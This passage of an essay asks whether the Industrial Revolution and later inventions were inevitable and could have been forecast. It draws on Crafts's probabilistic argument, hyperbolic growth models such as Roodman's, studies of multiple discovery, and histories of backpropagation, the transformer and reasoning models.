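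Historians have revised the urban figures in the same direction. In Rostow's table, about 17 per cent of people lived in towns in both countries in 1700. Voigtländer and Voth use estimates of 13.3 per cent for England and 9.2 per cent for France in that year, and 20.3 and 8.8 per cent in 1800. The two sets of figures may define a town differently, and Voigtländer and Voth warn that Maddison's income estimates are controversial. Still, the two economies are harder to describe as evenly matched now than they were in 1975.

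Voigtländer and Voth also used repeated computer simulations to try to estimate how likely Britain was to industrialise ahead of other countries. Their model starts in 1700 with a country's income, birth rates and capital. Random weather then produces good and bad harvests. Good harvests leave people with more to spend on manufactured goods, which encourages investment and makes industry more productive. In 1,000 simulated histories of England up to 1850, outcomes varied widely, and England's actual performance was in the better half. Starting from its own conditions in 1700, France had a less than 25 per cent chance of moving into manufacturing faster than Britain, and China had almost no chance.

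These results put the odds in Britain's favour at three to one or better, though luck still mattered. The figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose some of the model's settings to reproduce England's growth up to 1850. In addition, the luck in their model comes from the weather, whereas Crafts was mainly concerned with luck in invention.

Another difficulty is that Crafts assumes France would have had the first industrial revolution if it had made the decisive inventions first. He acknowledged that some historians would reject this, and Mokyr gives several reasons to doubt it. Chlorine bleaching, the Leblanc process for making soda and the continuous paper-making machine all came from abroad, and Britain was unusually good at improving foreign inventions and putting them to use. A Swiss cloth printer remarked in 1766 that for a thing to be perfect it had to be invented in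 France and worked out in England. So even if the spinning jenny had been invented in France, it might still have had its commercial success in Lancashire.

The two countries also did not search separately. O'Brien points out in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?* that Lancashire's cotton industry drew on techniques that craftsmen had perfected in India, the Ottoman Empire, Sweden and France. He considers it futile to separate the British and foreign parts of the achievement, and rejects using Britain's history as a model for industrialisation elsewhere. If knowledge crosses borders this easily, a forecaster may do better to estimate when an invention will first appear anywhere than to assess each country's chances.

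### The replies from Rostow and Landes

Rostow answered in 1978 with a comment called "No Random Walk", rejecting the idea that Britain's lead came about through a series of chance steps. He had argued in 1973 that Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of entrepreneurs who put inventions to use. Crafts replied, also in 1978, in "Entrepreneurship and a Probabilistic View of the British Industrial Revolution".

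The number of inventors and entrepreneurs matters, but a probabilistic account can easily include it. More people searching means a higher hazard rate, so Rostow's point suggests that Britain was the most likely country to industrialise first, but not that it was certain to. The two men were also closer on the other question than their exchange suggests, since both thought that an industrial revolution was very likely somewhere. Rostow had written in 1973 that if Britain had not led the way, a take-off would have come elsewhere in Europe or in the United States, probably without a long delay.

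The historian David Landes made a broader objection in "What Room for Accident in History?" (1994). According to Mokyr, Landes insisted that big processes need big causes, and thought it unrealistic that small initial differences could grow into an ever-widening gap. Mokyr replies that positive feedback can widen a small gap in this way. If a larger market makes goods cheaper to produce, and cheaper goods enlarge the market, a small early lead can keep growing. He adds that economies also contain forces that work against a leader, so anyone claiming positive feedback has to demonstrate it in each case.

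Mokyr's own challenge to Crafts is more precise. A coin that lands heads once needs no explanation, but one that lands heads dozens of times in a row should be examined. By 1830 Britain led in industries as different as engineering, chemicals and paper-making, which looks like a long run of heads.

How much this run proves depends on whether the tosses were independent. Suppose two equally matched countries compete for six inventions. If the contests are independent, the chance that one of them wins all six is about 3 per cent, so a clean sweep would be strong evidence that the countries were not equally matched. But if the winner of the first contest then has a 90 per cent chance of winning each of the others, the chance of a clean sweep is 59 per cent, and the five later wins are almost no evidence of which country was the favourite at the start.

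Britain's case probably lies between the two. Skilled mechanics moved between trades, and success with cotton machinery created work for machine-builders, so the contests were connected. But a lead in spinning doesn't obviously explain a lead in paper-making. Britain's success across many industries is therefore better evidence of a prior advantage than the spinning jenny alone.

Crafts later accepted that Britain had such an advantage. In 1995 he replied to Landes in an article on major inventions and growth in Britain and France. In *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?* (Crafts 1995), he wrote that economists using modern growth theory would easily identify a higher growth potential in eighteenth-century Britain than in France. He still found the timing of the acceleration hard to explain, and treated the major inventions as shocks from outside the economic system.

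Crafts took much the same view in 2014. He thought it was fairly easy to explain why Britain became highly industrialised early, since it had relatively high incomes, secure property and a large pool of skilled workers. But he thought the breakthroughs probably had a small chance of happening in any one year and a sizeable chance over the long run, so no one could have predicted their timing, or perhaps even their location. Mokyr later described the original article as influential and written "only partly tongue in cheek".

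Crafts's warning about inferring causes from a single victory still holds. His claim that the British economy's superiority was unproven has weakened, because historians have collected better evidence about conditions before the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster can use that kind of evidence, but needs a theory to estimate how much each condition raises the odds.

### What contemporaries expected

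Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, did not expect a takeoff of this kind. Macfarlane, following Wrigley, explains their reasoning. Food, fibre, timber and animal feed all came from the land. As population and output grew, farmers would have to work poorer soil or work the same soil harder, and each extra worker would add less output. Growth would make further growth more difficult, until the economy reached what they called a stationary state. Manufacturing faced the same limit because its materials also came from the land.

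The economists had good evidence for this view. Earlier civilisations had grown rich for a time and then stagnated or declined, and the Dutch Republic was a recent example. John Stuart Mill still applied the argument to manufacturing in the mid-nineteenth century. Their theory described the past well, but it left out how far coal could reduce the limits that land placed on production.

People at the time knew about the new machines. The Scottish merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that nobody could contemplate the progress of British manufactures without "wonder and astonishment". Ricardo added a chapter on machinery and its effect on employment to the third edition of his *Principles*. But as Mokyr observes, nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress would last. Contemporaries could see that industry was being mechanised, but the best theorists were wrong about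 how large the change would become. Income per head was growing by about half a per cent a year, too slowly for them to have discovered their mistake from statistics, even if these had existed.

### Reading conditions before the event

Someone assessing a takeoff that has not yet happened has a harder task than Crafts's historians, who at least had one result to study. She cannot know that her list of preconditions is complete, and a precondition that is absent may have a substitute. Her evidence can justify a hazard rate, the chance that takeoff happens in a given period if it hasn't already, but she could name a date with any confidence only if that rate were very high.

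A long period without a takeoff is also weaker evidence against one than it seems. Suppose an observer in 1700 thinks the decisive inventions are equally likely to have a combined hazard rate of 2.5 per cent or 0.5 per cent a year. After forty years without success, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 per cent to about 31 per cent, which is still too high to dismiss.

Smaller events that recur are more informative. If England and France had competed in five independent contests before the decisive one, and the favourite had a 60 per cent chance of winning each, five English wins would have moved the odds that England was the favourite from even to nearly 8:1. Failed attempts are also useful. An observer in the 1750s who wanted to know how soon someone would mechanise spinning would have learned more from counting the people trying to build a machine, and checking how well their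 latest models worked, than from measuring the prosperity of the two countries.

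## Growth models in which a takeoff was bound to come

Crafts conceded that the decisive inventions might have been almost certain to come somewhere by 1800. Other researchers have gone further and written equations for the growth of technology in which a takeoff must eventually happen, without any special cause. If one of these equations is right, a forecaster living long before the Industrial Revolution could have used it to predict that something like it would come, but it would have been much less help in predicting when.

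### Combining old goods to make new ones

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, start from tinkering. People make new goods by modifying something they already have or by putting several existing things together, as the makers of the first aeroplanes did with gliders and internal combustion engines. Their equation counts the kinds of goods in the world:

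Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ = P × [α₁C(Mₜ, 1) + α₂C(Mₜ, 2) + α₃C(Mₜ, 3) + α₄C(Mₜ, 4)]

Mₜ is the number of kinds of goods at step t, so the left side is the number of new kinds that appear in one step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to pick i goods out of M. P multiplied by αᵢ is the chance that a given set of i goods yields a new good worth making. The α's get smaller as i rises, because combining four goods is less likely to work than improving one. The general equation allows sets of any size, but Koppl and colleagues stop at four.

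They set P at about 0.0006 and αᵢ at 1/(6i)², which gives any particular set of four goods about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new good at each step. Fifty goods can form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four, and the equation then adds about 0.28 of a good per step, or one new good every three or four steps. A hundred goods can form 3.9 million sets of four, and the equation then adds more than four goods per step, about sixteen times as many as with fifty.

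Koppl and colleagues say that a low, unchanging P will produce a long stagnation and then a takeoff "with probability one". They support this with simulations rather than a proof, but the reason is fairly simple. Suppose new goods arrive at random and none ever disappears. The average wait for the next good is one step divided by the current pace. Once sets of four dominate, the pace rises roughly with the fourth power of M, so the waits shrink like 1, 1/16, 1/81 and so on. The sum of these waits is finite even if the series is endless, so the count is certain to pass every level.

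If people could only modify single goods, the pace would rise in proportion to M and the waits would shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, a series with no finite sum. The count would grow by a steady percentage forever, without a takeoff. The takeoff in the model therefore comes from combining goods.

Incomes need not rise during this process. Koppl and colleagues argue that before the Industrial Revolution, higher output mostly supported a larger population, so the average person stayed about as poor as before. Output grew faster than population only when technology was improving very fast.

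The equation makes two important assumptions. The first is that the net gain in goods is always positive, so a society can never lose crafts faster than it invents them. The second is that the number of attempts grows with the number of possible combinations, although a village of two hundred people can't try out 230,300 sets of tools, let alone 3.9 million. If the supply of people and time limits the attempts, the number of actual goods need not explode when the number of possible combinations does.

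### Why certainty gives no date

A simpler equation shows how little an inevitable takeoff tells anyone about timing. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let the number of goods grow according to

dM/dt = kM²

with M = 50 at the start and k = 0.00001. The solution is M = 50 ÷ (1 − 50kt), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1 ÷ (50k), or 2,000 years.

| Year | Kinds of goods | Growth per year |
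|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,800 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 1,900 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,990 | 10,000 | 10% |

The number of goods first takes a thousand years to double, then grows a hundredfold in the last thousand years before the final decade. Raising k by 10 per cent brings the end forward by about 180 years, and halving k delays it by 2,000 years.

Koppl and colleagues present their model as a "deflationary" explanation of the Industrial Revolution because it needs no special cause such as English institutions or Protestant religion. They do allow that bad institutions slow things down. They retell a story from the Roman writer Petronius, in which the emperor has a craftsman killed for inventing unbreakable glass, fearing it would make gold worthless. In their model, such behaviour lowers P, and the takeoff still comes. But a lower P could easily delay it by many centuries,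 so historians who point to secure property or respect for inventors may be right about why the takeoff came when and where it did, even if it was bound to come somewhere eventually.

The model doesn't predict the date independently either, because Koppl and colleagues chose its parameters to fit world output from AD 1 to 2015 and took population from historical estimates. With the values they list, the number of goods grows explosively after only about sixty steps, so each step would have to last about thirty years for the takeoff to fall around 1800.

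Someone living inside the illustration could do better if she knew the equation. Under this kind of hyperbolic growth, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate, so growth of 0.1 per cent a year means that 1,000 years remain. But she may not be able to tell early on that growth is hyperbolic. By year 1,000, the number of goods has risen by 10 per cent in the latest century and by 9.1 per cent in the century before. If she can't detect that difference, steady exponential growth with no takeoff fits her records just as well. By year 1,800, the two figures are 50 and 33 per cent, and the acceleration is obvious with 200 years left.

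### What starts the takeoff in other growth models

Economists have built several models in which stagnation turns into growth by itself. In Michael Kremer's model (1993), more people have more ideas, better techniques let the same land feed more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. Oded Galor and David Weil (2000) added education. As technology improves faster, schooling becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each, and the better-educated children improve technology further. Their model also explains the fall in birth rates that followed industrialisation.

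In the model of Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott (2002), people can produce goods with either an old method that needs land or a new one that doesn't. At first the new method is too inefficient to be worth using. Both methods keep improving, and eventually the new one becomes profitable and the economy escapes the limits of land. The transition is inevitable because Hansen and Prescott assume that the new method improves for centuries while nobody uses it. This is a large assumption, since much of what historians want to explain is how industrial techniques came to improve.

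In Robert Lucas's account of the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, a poor economy can stay poor indefinitely, and growth begins only after something from outside raises the return on acquiring skills. Roodman (2020) surveys these models in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* and mentions another, by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura, in which luck affects whether an economy settles at a low or a high income.

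All of these models can produce a long flat stretch followed by rapid growth, so finding that pattern in the historical record can't show which model is right. The takeoff is inevitable in a model largely because of what its builder chose to explain inside the model and what to leave outside it.

Charles Jones addressed the question directly in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). According to Roodman, he went furthest in matching such a model to historical data, beginning in 25,000 BC. His model includes Kremer's loop between people and ideas, which pushes the economy towards a takeoff. But the most important single factor in his simulated transition was a rise in inventors' share of output, as institutions gave them better rights over their ideas. In a simulation without that improvement, the takeoff came much later. A forecaster using Jones's model would therefore have had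 to predict changes in property law as well as population growth.

### Roodman's random histories

Most of these models follow a single path once their starting values are set. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted one that included luck, so that he could estimate how likely different histories were. His equation describes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

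dY = (sY¹⁺ᴮ + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y¹⁺ᴮ) dW

Y is gross world product and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term with s represents output people reinvest to produce more. δ is a steady rate of loss, as when knowledge disappears or equipment wears out. dW is a random shock, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Shocks have lasting effects because an early invention or a plague changes the base from which all later growth starts.

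B determines whether growth speeds up. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate on average. If B is above zero, growth can be hyperbolic, and Roodman calls the moment the curve becomes infinite an explosion. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means each doubling of output raises the underlying growth rate by nearly half.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) explains this acceleration with ordinary growth theory. An economy that doubles its workers, machines and skills doubles its output. If it also doubles the efficiency of its technology, output quadruples, leaving four times as much to reinvest. Roodman argues that the standard model of the 1950s produces steady rather than runaway growth only because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does.

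He fitted his equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and ran it many times from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty simulated histories, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. A takeoff was practically certain in this model, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance that it would never come, but its date was very uncertain. The median was 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

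Starting from the output of 2019 gives a much narrower range, with a median explosion year of 2047 and a 95 per cent range of about sixteen years either side. The version of the paper posted in 2026 still has the text of June 2020 and data that end in 2019, so 2047 is not a new estimate. Roodman does not expect infinite output, which is physically impossible. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might either accelerate again, most plausibly through AI, or collapse, which leaves the form of the next change almost entirely open.

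The choice of data has a surprisingly large effect on whether the takeoff looks inevitable at all.

| Data Roodman used | Estimate of B | Chance of no explosion, from the first date | Median explosion year, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 98% | 2060 |
| From 1 million BC, one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 61% | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 15% | 2073 |
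| From 10,000 BC, one figure a decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | Under one in a billion | 2047 |

In the first row, most of the simulated histories decay rather than take off, because the economy of a million years ago was so small that losses usually outweighed reinvestment. Roodman offers two explanations. Takeoff may really have been unlikely, and people can wonder about it only because they live in one of the few histories where it happened. Or the model, which he is sure is too simple, may fail because one set of parameters can't describe the world both before and after the invention of language. He prefers the later starting date partly for that second reason.

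Losses have the same effect in another of his simulations, which has no randomness. It tracks technology, machines, skills and population separately. When the first three start at 0.03117 units, the economy stagnates for millennia and then explodes around 1800. When they start at 0.03107, about a third of a per cent lower, it declines for good. Takeoff is certain in Koppl and colleagues' model because their equation leaves out the possibility of such a decline.

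Roodman also tested whether the industrial takeoff would have looked likely beforehand. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. A result at least that far from the median, in either direction, had a probability of about 0.1. Output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, although by then the data used to fit the model included earlier industrial growth. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model would predict from earlier data.

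A forecaster using this model in 1700 would have considered a takeoff on the actual scale possible but unlikely by 1820. She would also have needed estimates of world output that scholars only put together in the twentieth century. Before about 1500, there are often too few data points to fit the model at all. The model's misses in the nineteenth century suggest that the Industrial Revolution was more of a break than the model allows, and its recent misses are a reason to doubt the date of 2047.

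### Smooth acceleration or a few large steps

The strongest challenge to the hyperbolic view concerns the data on early growth. Garfinkel (2020) reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When Garfinkel fitted a growth curve to the population figures up to 1700, the exponent corresponding to Roodman's B could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration before the Industrial Revolution.

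Garfinkel thinks the evidence is at least as consistent with a single change in growth that took place over a few centuries, while the world moved from one type of economy to another. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, had few educated people and did almost no organised research. Industrial societies differ in all these respects, and he finds it easy to believe that they can simply grow faster. If so, the change was a one-off transition, and extending a curve through it would do little to help a forecaster predict whether another was coming.

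Paul Christiano, who had reviewed a draft, disagreed in the discussion below the article. He agreed that the early figures were very poor but thought the case for acceleration mostly held without them. If the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700 and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have sped up before industrialization.

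That argument depends heavily on one number, the figure for AD 1, as Christiano recognised. If that figure is too low, and growth over the next 1,500 years was only twofold, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth over the preceding 10,000 years. In Roodman's series, population grows about 42-fold over that period. Errors in the data could explain a gap between 42 and 100, but not one between 42 and 13,000.

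Christiano also objected that the step theory has more adjustable parameters than the smooth one, so it ought to fit the data better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel had listed seven features that distinguish farming societies from industrial ones, and Christiano asked why all seven changed at the same time. Garfinkel replied that historians generally believe they did, and that the features probably affected one another. He concluded that the two views were "at least comparably plausible".

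In his reply, Roodman conceded that growth quite plausibly accelerates in episodes, and he took seriously the possibility that the episodes are all in the past. But he objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B equals 1, the value Kremer found, when any value above zero eventually leads to an explosion. He also argued that judging which curve fits better requires stating how large the random errors are and how they behave, which most papers in this literature don't do.

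The point about B is mathematically correct, but the difficulty remains because Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 also includes zero. Roodman's estimate for population, 0.56, also uses data from the industrial era. Much of the evidence for acceleration seems to come from the period when the takeoff was already under way, and a forecaster in 1700 would not have had it.

### Hanson's growth modes

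The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that world output is a sum of several exponential curves, one for each way of life, such as toolmaking, farming or industry. Each curve grows at its own steady rate. In his model, the faster-growing ways of life were present in some tiny form from the beginning, and each went unnoticed until it grew large enough to matter.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a takeoff. An old economy has 1,000 units of output and grows by 0.1 per cent a year, while a new activity has one unit and grows by 2 per cent. After 200 years the new activity is still only 4 per cent of the total, and total growth is less than 0.2 per cent a year. After about 370 years it is half the total, and growth has passed 1 per cent. An observer would see little change in the total for two centuries, but by measuring the new activity separately could notice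 within a lifetime that it was doubling every 35 years, and work out roughly when it would take over. The observer would still have to pick it out from all the other small, fast-growing activities that soon stop growing.

Christiano thinks that most apparent jumps in world growth happen when a small group grows faster than everyone else until it is large enough to affect the total. He suggests that an automated part of the economy could do the same. If it doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to growth once it made up a tenth of output.

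Hanson used the pattern of past modes to estimate when the next would arrive and how fast it would be. Roodman reports that Hanson expected a doubling time measured in days. If each mode leads to a faster one, a series of steps points towards the same kind of explosion as the smooth hyperbola. Whether history moved in steps or in a curve therefore matters less for that conclusion than whether the accelerations will continue. But Hanson had only a few past transitions to go on, which is very little evidence for the timing or speed of another.

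### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the most famous forecast from a hyperbola in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted a curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates, assuming that people help one another to survive and multiply, so that a larger population grows faster. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were joking about the exact day, but Koppl and colleagues think they were sincere about the approximate year.

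In early October 2026, that Friday is about five weeks away, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. Much of the forecast's failure became visible only in the last twenty years. A simple hyperbola that passes through the 3 billion people of 1960 and ends on von Foerster's date gives about 7.6 billion for 2000, when the actual number was 6.1 billion. For 2019 it gives more than 25 billion, when the actual number was 7.6 billion. There was a much earlier warning in the population growth rate, which Roodman notes peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, eight years after the article appeared, and had halved by 2020.

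The hyperbola depended on a loop in which more people produced more ideas, the ideas raised output, and higher output led to more people. The last link held for most of history, when better harvests meant that more children were born or survived. It broke once incomes were well above subsistence and further increases went with smaller families. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. The other links did not fail in the same way, and world output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019.

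In 1960 the population curve fit the data extremely well, so nobody could have found this break by studying the fit. The separate links offered better evidence. Birth rates in several of the richest countries had fallen over the previous century as incomes rose, although the baby boom after the Second World War made the trend easy to doubt. A forecaster who asked whether richer people still had more children would have had good reason to distrust the date, even without knowing when the rest of the world would follow.

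## Whether discoveries depend on their discoverers

In the growth models of Kremer and of Koppl and colleagues, it doesn't matter who the inventors are. If one had died young, another would have done the same work before long. The main evidence for this view is that people have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed claims for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

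### Lists and counts of shared discoveries

In a 1922 article, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 cases in which two or more people independently made the same discovery or invention. Robert Merton, also a sociologist, later called these "multiples" and called a discovery made by only one person a "singleton". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. In 1961 he had gone further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He reasoned that scientists often drop their work when they learn that someone else has made the discovery first, so the record shows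 one discoverer where there would soon have been two. This surely happens, but it makes the proposal hard to disprove, because a defender can explain any apparent lack of rivals by saying that they gave up.

Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, made a similar case about technology as part of a criticism of patent law. Eight people developed steamboats at about the same time, and the engineers Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within months of each other. Noyce was sure that otherwise someone else would soon have invented it. Lemley concluded that almost every significant technology was invented independently by two or more teams at nearly the same time. The exceptions he found were mostly accidents, such as the mould that contaminated Alexander Fleming's bacteria and led to penicillin. Among deliberate inventions, the clearest exception was the photocopier,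 which Chester Carlson invented decades before anyone else developed anything similar.

Ogburn and Thomas's list can't show that almost all inventions are made independently by more than one person, because they collected only inventions that were. Their 148 cases would be most of 200 inventions but a tiny part of 100,000. Lemley's case histories have a similar weakness, since he chose famous inventions.

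*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Brian Potter, 2025) estimates how often people work independently on the same invention. Potter took about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, a list made for another purpose, and searched the history of each for other inventors. He counted a description of the idea only if it included a mechanism that might have worked. For 105 of the inventions (55 per cent) he found some independent effort by someone else, and for 72 (38 per cent) more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The shares changed little over the period and were similar for mechanical, chemical and electrical inventions.

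Because rivals often knew something of each other's work, Potter had to judge which efforts were independent. He left out Thomas Hancock's method of vulcanising rubber because Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In other cases he generally trusted historians who called the efforts independent. He also had to decide what counted as the same invention. Julius Lilienfeld patented a transistor in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time, and Potter counts the patent as an earlier description. The same problem arises with scientific papers, since some pairs are "more identical than others", according to an article in INSEAD Knowledge about simultaneous discoveries.

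Independent discovery is much less common in ordinary research. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews a 1966 survey in which 1.2 per cent of 1,947 academics reported that someone had beaten them to the result of their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5 per cent. A later study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in one database, found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9 per cent of proteins. Among American patents, the share was only about 0.02 per cent, judging by formal disputes over who invented something first.

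### From the share of multiples to the length of the wait

Shared discoveries would allow a forecaster to estimate how long the world would have waited without the first inventor, if attempts succeed at random. Suppose that many rivals are working on a problem and that each has a small chance of success. Their combined hazard rate is λ per year, and after the first success they continue in ignorance of it for w years, until the news reaches them. The number of further successes in that time follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of none is e^(−λw). So

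share of multiples = 1 − e^(−λw)

Potter's 38 per cent gives λw = 0.48, so rivals would have produced an average of about half a further success before the news stopped them. If each rival had a one in ten chance of succeeding in that time, there were about five rivals. Without the first inventor, the average wait would be 1/λ, or w ÷ 0.48. That is about four years if news takes two years to reach the rivals, ten years if it takes five, and twenty-one if it takes ten.

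The answer therefore depends heavily on w, which Potter's count doesn't supply. News could travel very slowly in the nineteenth century. Inventors proposed or built electric telegraphs in 1804, 1809 and 1816, and Samuel Morse seems to have known nothing of them when he began work on his own in 1832.

The formula also assumes that every invention attracts the same amount of effort. If instead 40 per cent of inventions had no rivals, and rivals for the other 60 per cent would on average have produced one further success before the news arrived, the share of multiples would still be 38 per cent. But with w at five years, inventions in the larger group would on average have come five years later without their inventors, while those in the smaller group might never have been made. The overall share would be the same if every invention had faced a delay of about ten years, so it can't be used to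 tell the two cases apart.

Clancy presents good evidence that research effort is very uneven. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group, and scientists could mostly tell beforehand which proteins would matter. He calculates that if rivals have a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making a discovery each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that none of them makes it within twenty years. At 10 per cent a year, that chance falls to 12 per cent. He concludes that important ideas, unlike details, have plenty of potential discoverers. The ideas most likely to depend on one person are those whose importance nobody recognises until later. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and still has a high share of multiples, though Potter considers this only weak evidence because he did not count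 such ideas separately.

When a discovery stays secret, researchers can see more directly how long it takes someone else to make it. The English scientist Henry Cavendish left much of his work on electricity unpublished, so the people who later repeated it were not copying him. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law of electrical force in 1785, about twelve years after Cavendish had found it. Georg Ohm published the relation between voltage and current in 1827, 46 years after Cavendish's experiments on it. The Cold War similarly separated Soviet and Western mathematicians. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on a kind of problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years.

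### Inventions that came late

Merton allowed that discoveries do not always appear as soon as their main ingredients are present. In a passage that Crafts quotes, he wrote that some could have come "generations, even centuries" earlier. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* lists possible examples of late inventions, including the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine, and points out that a delay needs explaining only if it was abnormally long.

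To judge whether a delay was abnormal, we need to know when the ingredients were ready, and the bicycle shows how hard that is. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a crude, steerable two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. It was very late, since it was mostly wood and a good carriage-maker could probably have built one centuries earlier. The useful, chain-driven bicycle of 1885 was not very late, because it also depended on light steel tubing, wire-spoked wheels and precise bearings, which no carriage-maker of 1700 could have bought.

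Bad luck can't explain the longest delays. If rivals had a 10 per cent chance of success in every year after the ingredients were ready, a wait of more than a century would happen less than once in 30,000 times. Either something was still missing or hardly anyone was trying. Lemley cites a history that names six independent inventors of the telescope in 1608 and 1609, though spectacle-makers had by then been grinding lenses for about three hundred years. A high share of discoveries made independently by several people therefore shows that the yearly chance of success was high around the time of the discovery, but not that it had been high for long.

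Counting attempts at an invention, as an observer of mechanical spinning could have done in the 1750s, can still mislead about timing. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his in America. Someone who counted them could have been fairly confident that a working reaper would come, but could have expected it too soon many times during those 45 years.

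### Backpropagation

Neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, consist of layers of simple units connected by weights. Training one requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the output. Backpropagation calculates this for all the weights together by working backwards from the output through the layers, repeatedly applying the chain rule from seventeenth-century calculus.

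Several people found backpropagation. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used a similar backward calculation for flight paths around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method for computer programs in 1970 without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper in *Nature* that led many researchers to use it.

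This is strong evidence that someone would have found backpropagation whichever of these people had been missing. By the mid-1980s, the absence of any one of them would probably have delayed it by a year or two at most. The history is much less useful for predicting timing. About 25 years separated the flight-path calculations from the *Nature* paper, and another 26 passed before AlexNet, a network trained by backpropagation, won the ImageNet contest. A forecaster who knew the whole method in 1970 would still have had no good way to predict when it would succeed.

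### The transformer

The transformer is the network design used in most large language models. Earlier translation systems usually read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares every word with the others using a calculation called attention, and can process all the words of a training sentence at once. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in the paper "Attention Is All You Need".

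The transformer's main components were recent. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation system in 2014, and two techniques that make deep networks easier to train followed in 2015 and 2016. In May 2017 a team at Facebook published a translation system that, like the transformer, did not process text word by word, though it combined attention with convolution, which processes a few neighbouring words at a time. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the Facebook system scored 25.2, and the smaller version of the transformer scored 27.3 using about a third of the training compute.

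By Potter's standards, the Facebook system nearly achieved the same goal by a different method. This supports the view that a fast, parallel way to process language would have arrived in about 2017 without Google's team. It is less certain that the method would have been the transformer. No other team is known to have reached the full design independently, but this is weak evidence that the design depended on Google's team, because its publication gave everyone else a reason to stop looking.

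Whether the transformer came promptly or late also depends on the definition used. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that a simplified form of it is mathematically equivalent to a network Schmidhuber had proposed in the early 1990s. By that looser definition, the central idea existed for about 25 years before there were computers and data that could make good use of it.

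### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful attempts, making the model more likely to repeat what worked. OpenAI published graphs showing that the model scored higher with more of this training and with more time to work on each answer, but it kept the method's details secret.

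In January 2025, a little over four months later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published similar models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, within days of each other. Both teams relied heavily on rewarding correct final answers and reported that they had managed without some more elaborate techniques, such as searching through a branching tree of possible steps. On a difficult American mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and k1.5 scored 77.5.

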